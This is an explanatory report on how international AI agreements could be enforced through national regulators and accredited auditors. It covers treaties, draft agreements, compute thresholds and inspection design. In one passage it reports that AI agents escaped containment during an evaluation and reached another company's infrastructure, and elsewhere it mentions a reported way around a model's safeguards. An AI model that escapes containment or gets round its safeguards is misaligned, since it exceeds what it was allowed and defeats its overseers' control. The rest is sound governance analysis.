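# Delegated enforcement of international AI agreements by national authorities and accredited auditors

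## What international AI agreements exist and what delegated enforcement means

In delegated enforcement, an international body sets common rules and oversees the national regulators or private auditors who do most of the checking and punishing. Civil aviation, merchant shipping and anti-doping already use versions of this system. It matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because any new international body in that field would start with few inspectors and no police.

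In this report, the *central body* is the multilateral organisation that sets the rules and oversees those who enforce them. A *national authority* is the domestic regulator or institute that applies the agreement inside one state. An *accredited auditor* is a private or non-profit body formally recognised as competent to check compliance. A *deputy* is a national authority or accredited auditor acting on behalf of the agreement. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

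As of late November 2026, no binding treaty on frontier AI appears to exist for a deputy to enforce. The existing arrangements are a human-rights convention that has not entered into force, a new organisation for cooperation, a voluntary declaration, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a United Nations process that has not yet opened treaty negotiations.

### The agreements in late 2026

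The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from Council of Europe members.

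Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The full obligations apply only after ratification and entry into force. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls a treaty at this stage "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty, but its effect so far is mostly to signal support.

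The Parties themselves would carry out the Convention. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), as printed by the Council of the European Union, obliges each Party to adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". Each must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. Each must also address the risks from all other private activity, including most of what frontier developers do, but can choose how. A Party states its choice in a declaration, which it may amend at any time. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles directly to private firms, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures".

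The Convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption could cover recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that this and similar incidents all happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. A lawyer could argue that the Convention applies to such tests because of their potential for such interference, but would have to argue this case by case.

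The Convention's central body is a Conference of the Parties, made up of the Parties' representatives. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty and help settle disputes amicably, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, attributes the treaty's looseness to a compromise between strong obligations and wide participation. European negotiators wanted many signatories and could accept a flexible text because their own AI law would bind firms in Europe anyway. American negotiators, who had no comprehensive domestic AI law, pressed for high-level principles and a focus on government uses. Civil society groups asked for independent oversight and warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would become a mere declaration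 of principles. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for private firms and national security to limit the Convention's effect.

China has backed a different kind of institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. Sytnik, a member of a Russian advisory council on the BRICS group of states, notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion piece that goes through the published agreement, that none of them belongs to the G7 or the EU.

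WAICO rests on a treaty, so its members will have legal obligations, but according to Sytnik's description these mostly concern how the organisation is run. A council gives each state one vote and decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The only other permanent organ is a secretariat. The agreement covers only civilian AI and creates no standing body of independent technical experts. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. The organisation intends to help align AI rules and technical standards, and member states would presumably then each apply those standards in their own way.

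It is unclear whether the WAICO agreement is in force. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first state to ratify it. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

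The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a France-led declaration of 9 November, deals more directly with frontier AI but is not binding. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Global News also lists Japan. The American and Chinese governments did not join, nor did Google and Meta. The companies promise to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format so that outsiders can compare models.

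It is unclear who would hold the companies to the declaration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The signatories concede part of this point in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

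The dialogue between the United States and China has even less legal substance. The Business Times' *Waico* (2026), an opinion piece, dates the announcement to 26 September 2026 and describes the dialogue as a practical attempt to put guardrails around the two countries' technological rivalry. The talks may lead to rules, but the dialogue itself gives regulators none to apply. The two governments would have to carry out anything that resulted from it.

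The United Nations General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The more ambitious proposals come from individual governments. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but those of the United States and China did not. The call asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36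 countries had signed a declaration that urges the General Assembly to open negotiations.

None of this creates obligations yet. Biometric Update identifies two questions that a convention would leave open and that bear directly on delegation. The first is whether states would recognise evaluations from other jurisdictions, and the second is whether member states would keep the power to enforce or give it to an international body.

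### Audit, certification, accreditation and recognition

These words have fairly settled meanings in the inspection of ordinary goods and services, and much confusion in AI policy comes from using one in place of another. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a future treaty requires developers to test a model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release if its training used more computation than a set limit. Such a limit is called a *compute threshold*, and policymakers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer in a member state called Northland has just trained a model above the threshold.

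The central body has already published a standard that sets out which tests to run, how much access the testers need, and what result rules out a release. It has also checked that Northland's law lets the regulator demand documents and stop a release, and that the regulator employs people who can read a test report critically. It therefore puts the regulator on its list. This is *recognition*, in which one body formally accepts another's status or findings. The proposed International AI Organization would focus on this step, certifying states instead of companies.

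Northland's regulator has too few staff to test every model, so it relies on a private testing laboratory. First, the regulator or a specialist accreditation body must check that the laboratory is competent by assessing its methods, staff, security and independence from developers. *Accreditation* is the resulting formal statement that the laboratory is competent, and it does not show whether any particular model is safe.

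The laboratory now visits the developer and conducts an *audit*, in which it gathers evidence and compares it with criteria fixed in advance. Testing without agreed criteria can produce valuable findings, but it is not an audit. An evaluation measures what a model can do, whereas an audit determines whether the developer has met the standard. Evaluation results may form a large part of the auditor's evidence, but the auditor can also examine records and security practices or interview staff.

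If the evidence is good enough, the developer receives a *certificate*, a formal statement that the model meets the standard. The laboratory might issue it, or the regulator might do so based on the laboratory's report. Every *certification* has a scope, which is hard to define for AI because developers keep changing their models after release. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and that someone should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures. Otherwise, a certificate for the version tested in the laboratory would remain in force after the model had changed.

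Some months later the central body sends its own team to rerun a sample of the tests. This *back-check* is a repeat inspection to find out whether the first was honest and correct. The central body needs this check because each statement in the chain is evidence of something different. The laboratory can deserve its accreditation and still conduct a poor audit, and a regulator can have excellent legal powers and choose not to use them.

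### The regulator-intermediary-target model

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017) describe such chains in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. They note that theories of regulation usually involve two parties, a regulator and the target whose behaviour it wants to change. They add a third, the intermediary, which acts with the regulator to affect the target. They write the simplest case as R → I → T.

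The letters stand for roles, and one organisation can hold several. Northland's regulator is an intermediary for the central body, but it is also the regulator in its dealings with the laboratory, which is then the intermediary, with the developer as target. The invented case is therefore R → I₁ → I₂ → T, where R is the central body, I₁ the national authority, I₂ the accredited auditor and T the developer. Northland's government may be a target too, if the treaty limits what states may do with AI. The regulator would then have to check its own government, which is much more awkward than checking a company.

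Information about the developer reaches the central body through the same chain that carries its instructions, so the central body knows mainly what the laboratory told the regulator and what the regulator chose to pass on. Each link can lose or soften some of that information. An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees has a motive to soften what it reports, as does a regulator that wants its national industry to prosper. With a longer chain, the central body needs fewer staff but knows less about the developer.

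### Implementation, orchestration and mutual recognition

Here, a deputy applies the agreement's rules and holds a status that the central body granted, can check and can revoke. Several familiar arrangements look similar but lack at least one of these features.

Nearly every treaty relies on states to carry it out, but that alone does not make their regulators delegated enforcers. If Norway ratifies the Framework Convention and a Norwegian agency applies the convention's principles to a company, that is *implementation*, because the agency is acting in Norway's name to meet Norway's obligation. If the agency does this badly, the Conference of the Parties can discuss the matter and make a recommendation, but it has no list of approved enforcers from which to remove the agency.

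In *orchestration*, an international organisation works through intermediaries over which it has no authority. Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Snidal and Bernhard Zangl (2015), in *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, describe organisations that enlist willing partners and offer them support such as money, guidance or public endorsement. This has the same R → I → T form as delegation, but a partner that disagrees can leave. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new international bodies, lists as an open design question whether an AI institution should be tightly centralised or orchestrate the work of many others. WAICO, which plans to coordinate standards and joint projects, looks like a candidate orchestrator, and so would any secretariat that grew up around the Paris Call.

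*Mutual recognition* is an arrangement in which states accept each other's audits. If Northland and neighbouring Southland agree to it, a developer needs only one audit to sell in both. They can do this without a central body, and even with somewhat different rules, provided that each trusts the other's inspectors. Such trust is scarce in AI. When Balakrishnan made his proposal at the United Nations, he said the obstacle was that countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology. A central body could help by inspecting Southland's regulator and publishing its findings, so that Northland could rely on those instead of Southland's word.

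Existing regimes often combine these arrangements, so the labels apply better to particular relationships than to whole organisations. As a practical test, a relationship counts as deputising if the central body can respond to bad work by withdrawing the enforcer's status under the agreement. If the central body can only criticise the state or stop helping a partner, the arrangement is weaker than deputising.

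### Where the power to compel comes from

An international organisation ordinarily has no right to enter a data centre against the owner's will, fine a company or block a product from sale. The word "deputise" is therefore misleading in one respect, because it implies that the organisation has such powers to delegate. These powers come from domestic statutes, and domestic courts supervise their use. Technical standards do not supply them either. Biometric Update points out that standards can define what evidence an AI system must leave behind, but governments must decide who inspects and what penalty follows a failure.

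In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. No existing international arrangement could have produced that result. The episode also raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. An international agreement that relies on national powers would raise similar questions.

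States usually begin by promising in a treaty to give their regulators certain powers. National legislatures then pass the laws, and the central body examines and recognises the result. This recognition certifies powers that the regulator already has. The EU is a partial exception. Its institutions can fine companies directly because member states agreed to transfer an unusual amount of authority to them.

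A central body can therefore threaten a national regulator's standing abroad, but not its domestic powers. If it withdraws recognition from Northland's regulator, the regulator can still raid offices, impose fines and use every other power that Northland's law confers. But other states may stop accepting its certificates, and if the agreement ties trade to recognition, Northland's developers may lose customers. The strength of the sanction depends largely on the benefits that other states attach to recognition. Losing accreditation is harsher for an auditor, because a private laboratory usually has no coercive power. It enters the developer's premises under a contract or because a statute obliges the developer to let it in, and without accreditation it may lose most of its business.

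### A borderline case

The EU's position under the Framework Convention is somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, its general law on AI. Once the Convention is in force, a European regulator that fines a developer under the AI Act may therefore also be implementing an international agreement. Because the regulator has coercive power and the EU will have to report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done, this could easily look like delegated enforcement to an outside observer.

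This is implementation under the definition above, because the Conference did not select these regulators and the Convention's article on its functions gives it no power to inspect their work or withdraw their status. The Conference's recommendations concern the Convention's interpretation and application. The Convention also seems to have changed little about what European regulators will do, since Hoxtell found that EU officials negotiated it knowing that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy it.

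Within the EU, however, the same regulator may be close to a deputy, because EU institutions set common rules and supervise how national authorities apply them. When the regulator imposes a fine, it can have one relationship with the EU and a different one with the Council of Europe, so whether it is a deputy depends on which institution is meant.

The Convention could also change. Its preamble describes it as a framework that further instruments may supplement, and the Conference of the Parties is responsible for considering supplements and amendments. A protocol could set competence criteria for national AI regulators and let the Conference examine the regulators, publish a list of those that passed and remove any that later fell short. If the Parties adopted such a protocol, European regulators would become deputies of the Convention, possibly without any change to the AI Act.

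## Why delegate, and which tasks should stay with the central body

A protocol that delegated enforcement to European regulators would be worth having only if they could do some of the work better than the central body's own inspectors. The case for delegation has four premises: there are too many sites for one inspectorate, states guard their sovereignty, foreign inspectors may learn secrets, and only domestic law can compel a company to comply. Each is partly true, but they support delegating different tasks, and even together they do not support delegating everything.

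### The argument from scale

Suppose an agreement covers 300 sites, inspectors visit each site six times a year, and each visit takes 20 inspector-days (for example, five people for four days). The central body needs 300 × 6 × 20 = 36,000 inspector-days a year. If one inspector can spend 180 days a year in the field, 200 inspectors can do the work. With 30,000 sites and the same assumptions, the central body needs 20,000 inspectors. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the case for delegation depends on what counts as a site.

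Few developers train frontier models, which weakens the case for delegating their oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. It also estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and names only eight developers in that calculation. The model and staff counts have probably grown since. Even so, a central body that only had to watch developers would need just 40 auditors to station two at each of 20 companies. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

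Data centres are more numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents. These counts include data centres that do no AI work, and the count of large ones probably misses some corporate and Chinese facilities. On the invented schedule, each site takes two-thirds of an inspector's year, so the large facilities would need about 220 to 880 inspectors and the wider group about 6,700 to 20,000.

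The number of sites covered is also likely to rise. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering the same capabilities, the central body would have to lower its threshold at the same rate, so a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall to 100 in a little over four years. An inspectorate that was large enough in the first year might be far too small by the fifth.

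Delegation is one of several ways to handle a large number of sites. The MIRI draft lets its technical body order states to move their chips into fewer facilities, which leaves fewer sites to inspect. Instruments could also replace some visits, but probably not soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. The number of sites is therefore a strong reason to delegate if an agreement covers small clusters before the instruments are ready, but a weak one if it covers only the largest facilities.

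### Sovereignty, secrets and the power to compel

States have accepted foreign inspectors when the stakes were high and the access was mutual. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. But no state has yet used that right, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out. Even MIRI's draft agreement, which would halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state. Frequent visits by foreigners are presumably harder to accept than rare ones, so sovereignty is a reason to give routine work to national authorities, but a weaker objection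 to occasional back-checks by the central body.

An inspector who counts chips learns little beyond the size of a facility, but one who reviews a training run can learn most of what makes a developer competitive. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any planned run above 10²² FLOP, including all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. An American company would therefore have to show its methods to Chinese officials. The inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they will remember some of what they read. Using auditors from the developer's home state avoids this problem, but that state's government may not want to learn of breaches.

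The need for domestic law is a good reason to delegate punishment to national authorities, but it does not settle who should check compliance. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 to bind American companies. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to admit international inspectors, who would then rely on domestic law without being domestic officials. But national courts would normally expect a national authority to bring prosecutions and seek fines or seizures.

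### What each link loses

The main drawback of delegation is that each step lets some breaches go unpunished. Suppose that in Northland, the invented member state, accredited auditors detect 80% of breaches and report 70% of those they detect, and the regulator acts on 60% of the reports. Then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, so about 34% of breaches end in a sanction. Out of 1,000 breaches, the auditors miss 200 and don't report another 240, and the regulator doesn't act on 224. None of the three rates looks scandalous by itself, so someone who reviewed only the auditors or only the regulator could easily miss how badly the whole system performs.

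Direct inspection would not necessarily do better. Northland's auditors report 56% of breaches to the regulator. Central inspectors who reported everything they found would have to detect more than 56% to beat that, which may be hard because they visit six times a year and do not know the staff. Delegation is worthwhile when the additional breaches that deputies detect through better access outnumber those they withhold.

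The same arithmetic can help the central body decide where to put its effort. Raising the auditors' detection rate from 80% to 95% would increase the share of breaches sanctioned only to about 40%, while getting the regulator to act on 90% of reports instead of 60% would increase it to about 50%. The second option might also be cheaper, because the central body could require auditors to send it copies of their reports and then ask the regulator what it did about each one.

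The example makes a significant simplification by treating all breaches as equally serious. A regulator may be most reluctant to act against its country's largest developer. In that case, the lost cases would include some of the most dangerous ones, and the 34% figure would make the system look more effective than it is.

### Three designs

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed of the published designs. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a declared facility. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would oversee a Coalition Technical Body. The draft centralises "only those few functions which must be centralized". Some of the body's staff would review training runs and oversee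 the consolidation of chips, but it would not be a central inspectorate in the usual sense, because the two countries would verify compliance in parallel, using their own inspectors and intelligence services. Neither country would be acting as a delegate, since no higher authority could withdraw its status.

A version of the treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to a central inspectorate. Its *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Technical Secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats. A majority of this Council could approve a challenge inspection. The draft with a two-member Council would require consensus and makes no exception for a member whose own facility is under suspicion, so either power could apparently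 veto an inspection of itself.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies more on existing bodies. AI safety institutes, government organisations that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and audit models above it at intervals during development. Accredited private bodies could audit the developers' security and governance. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that development paused. Of the three designs, this is the closest to delegated enforcement, but it has no clear central body. The institutes would form a network. The proposal does not settle what happens if one institute clears a model that another would stop, or who could expel an institute for poor work. It does suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections, since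 this could reduce suspicion between states.

Embedded auditors would shorten the chain of delegation. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including having the verification authorities supply full-time auditors and place them inside selected high-risk organisations, such as today's leading developers. There is a domestic precedent in the US, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A developer could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and the auditor's findings would reach the authority without passing through a national regulator. If embedded auditors in Northland reported every breach they detected, the share sanctioned would rise from 34% to only 48%, because the regulator would still ignore 40% of the reports.

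Under this arrangement, an auditor who spends years inside one company may come to share its outlook. Scher also describes a milder alternative in which organisations keep records of meetings, code changes and computing workloads, and give inspectors the ones they request. Developers would accept this more readily, but it would provide weaker evidence. Scher leaves open who should staff the verification authority, but thinks inspection bodies would probably have to be international, because national ones might be too lenient with their own side and foreign ones might overreach.

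### Who should do each task

Whether to delegate a task depends on who can access the evidence, who can legally act, and who has an incentive to do the work honestly. The MIRI draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty divide the tasks as follows.

| Task | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Technical body proposes changes, and any Council member can veto them | Safety institutes set and revise the threshold |
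| Registering chips | States send registers to the technical body | Firms report chip sales and purchases, and cloud providers report customers' use |
| Routine inspection | States inspect, and the technical body coordinates | Private bodies audit developers, and an international institution may inspect sites |
| Model testing | Technical body monitors approved training runs | Safety institutes or other public bodies test models |
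| Emergency stops | Technical body orders a pause | Institutes judge the risk, and states enforce the pause |
| Finding undeclared facilities | Intelligence services, domestic police and whistleblowers | Remote sensing, inspections, customs and financial data |
| Declaring a breach | Executive Council | No separate procedure |

**Setting rules** should stay with the central body. National authorities may know their own industries better, but each has an incentive to choose limits that its developers will accept. Even people with similar fears about AI choose very different limits. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give a compute threshold above which training should be illegal, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. National authorities and auditors using such different thresholds would hardly be enforcing the same agreement. The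 rule-maker must also be able to change rules quickly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

**Registering chips** is partly a job for the central body, because production is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A small central inspectorate could monitor these plants itself. Taiwan's status complicates this, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

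National authorities have the sales records and police powers to trace chips that scatter after sale. The MIRI draft requires states to register their clusters within 120 days, update the registration at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. The central body should hold the combined register, because a chip that leaves Northland's list should appear on another state's, and only someone with both lists can notice if it doesn't.

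**Routine inspection** is the easiest task to delegate. National inspectors can visit often and handle trade secrets under domestic law. Their incentives are the main weakness, so the central body needs to check their work by repeating some visits. If national inspectors covered 30,000 sites on the hypothetical schedule and the central body repeated one visit in 20, it would need 1,000 inspectors of its own. For 300 sites, it would need ten.

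Better instruments would make those back-checks more powerful. Two 2025 reports, Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, set out technical methods for verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both combine on-site inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, measurements on and around the chips, and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also includes rerunning declared workloads to check the declarations. With such data, the central body could test a deputy's report without sending anyone to the site.

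For now, though, much of the evidence would come from the developers. Ansari notes that the EU's compute rules, like the US rules adopted in 2023 and later revoked, rely on figures that companies report themselves. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who don't cooperate.

**Model testing** is harder to delegate. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because these tests require security clearances and deep access. Other states would then have to accept results they could not reproduce. The tests are also immature. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's performance, and the United Kingdom's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as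 safe. Two competent, honest institutes could therefore reach different results. The central body could probably contribute most by setting the test procedure and sending observers to some tests.

**Emergency stops** depend on the power of national governments, as with the American directive to Anthropic in June 2026. But a government may want a dangerous training run to continue, especially if its armed forces expect to use the model. One solution is to let either the national authority or the central body stop a run, but let only the central body restart it. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. It makes sense to require more agreement for a restart, because a mistaken restart could do far more harm than the time and money wasted by a mistaken stop.

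### Finding undeclared facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared capacity. They expect the search for undeclared capacity to fail first as compute thresholds fall. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a declared facility are doing, they can have its power cut, and if they cannot track new chips, states can halt production at the few plants that make them. Undeclared facilities have no comparable fallback because someone has to find them first.

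Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip counts from the research organisation Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch has located about 15% in specific facilities, although it looked only for large, visible facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but not necessarily to a location. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on how large a hidden cluster could be, though it is not evidence that anyone has built one.

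Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection becomes much harder below that size. This limit rests on a single open study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but also that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities above the limit, with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would regulate clusters about 600 times smaller than the limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate.

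The host state's police have the best access for this search, because they can demand sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. But they have the least incentive to find a facility that their own government runs. Rival governments have a strong incentive to look but must rely mostly on satellites and espionage. The central body would have few sources of its own. Scher and colleagues think that building a full intelligence service inside such a body would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch one another.

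The search therefore has to be shared. National authorities can pursue private offenders, foreign intelligence services can watch governments, and the central body can compare their information and send inspectors. The central body also needs its own channel for whistleblowers, since an engineer on a secret state project cannot safely report it to that state's regulator. The MIRI draft provides such a channel and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. If the tracking of new chips works, most of the search will happen in the agreement's first months, when the central body will have the least experience.

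### Declaring a breach

A national authority can find that a company has broken the rules, but it cannot credibly clear its own government, so a finding about a state has to come from outside that state. Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of a violation sends it a notice and informs the Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council can decide that a violation occurred. It can then order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

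A two-member Council that acts by consensus seems unlikely ever to find against the United States or China. The 15-member version could outvote either of them, but a power that expected to lose such votes might refuse to join. The central body could partly avoid this dilemma by separating the technical finding from the political response. Its inspectors would publish what they found, for example that 3,000 registered chips were missing from a facility, and the Council would vote only on the consequences. A powerful state could still veto the penalty but not suppress the finding. The central body would need its own inspectors to have visited the facility, so it should keep a small inspectorate even if deputies do nearly all the routine work.

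## Certifying states instead of companies: the International AI Organization proposal

A central body could work with far fewer inspectors if it checked regulators instead of data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify that a state's laws and regulator meet an international standard (*jurisdictional certification*), and certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. The proposal is modelled on the UN agencies for aviation (ICAO) and shipping (IMO) and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

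### From standards to a certificate

The IAIO would first work with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. Each state would put the standards into domestic law in whatever form suited its legal system, and its own regulator would license and inspect companies. The IAIO would then check whether the state's statutes contain the standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them, and would certify the state if both conditions were met.

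Capacity is much harder to check than statutes. Trager and colleagues suggest judging a regulator by results, as the FATF does when it assesses states against 11 defined outcomes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public information to grade countries' rules for AI agents (systems that act with some independence) from S down to D. The top grade requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, plus some regulatory action. Public searches of this kind could establish that Northland has a statute and has used it, but not that its regulator ignores 40% of the reports it receives. To find that out, the IAIO's auditors would have to read the regulator's files.

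### The three licences

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which every certified state would have to require three kinds of licence. The first would cover each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware, and either the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The second would cover companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computation, which the paper does not specify. These companies would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects, and would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who train frontier models.

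Training runs had passed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold before the proposal appeared. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the threshold. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no run had yet passed 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the threshold, and thought that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. Scher and colleagues estimate that dozens of models had passed the threshold by mid-2025, so the licence would now cover many that are well behind the frontier.

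The International AI Organization proposal expected the threshold to change as algorithms improved, but the right direction is not obvious. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few leading systems. But the MIRI draft cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 could match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 used. A government that thinks GPT-4-level models need a licence should keep the threshold where it is or lower it, while one that does not could raise it a long way.

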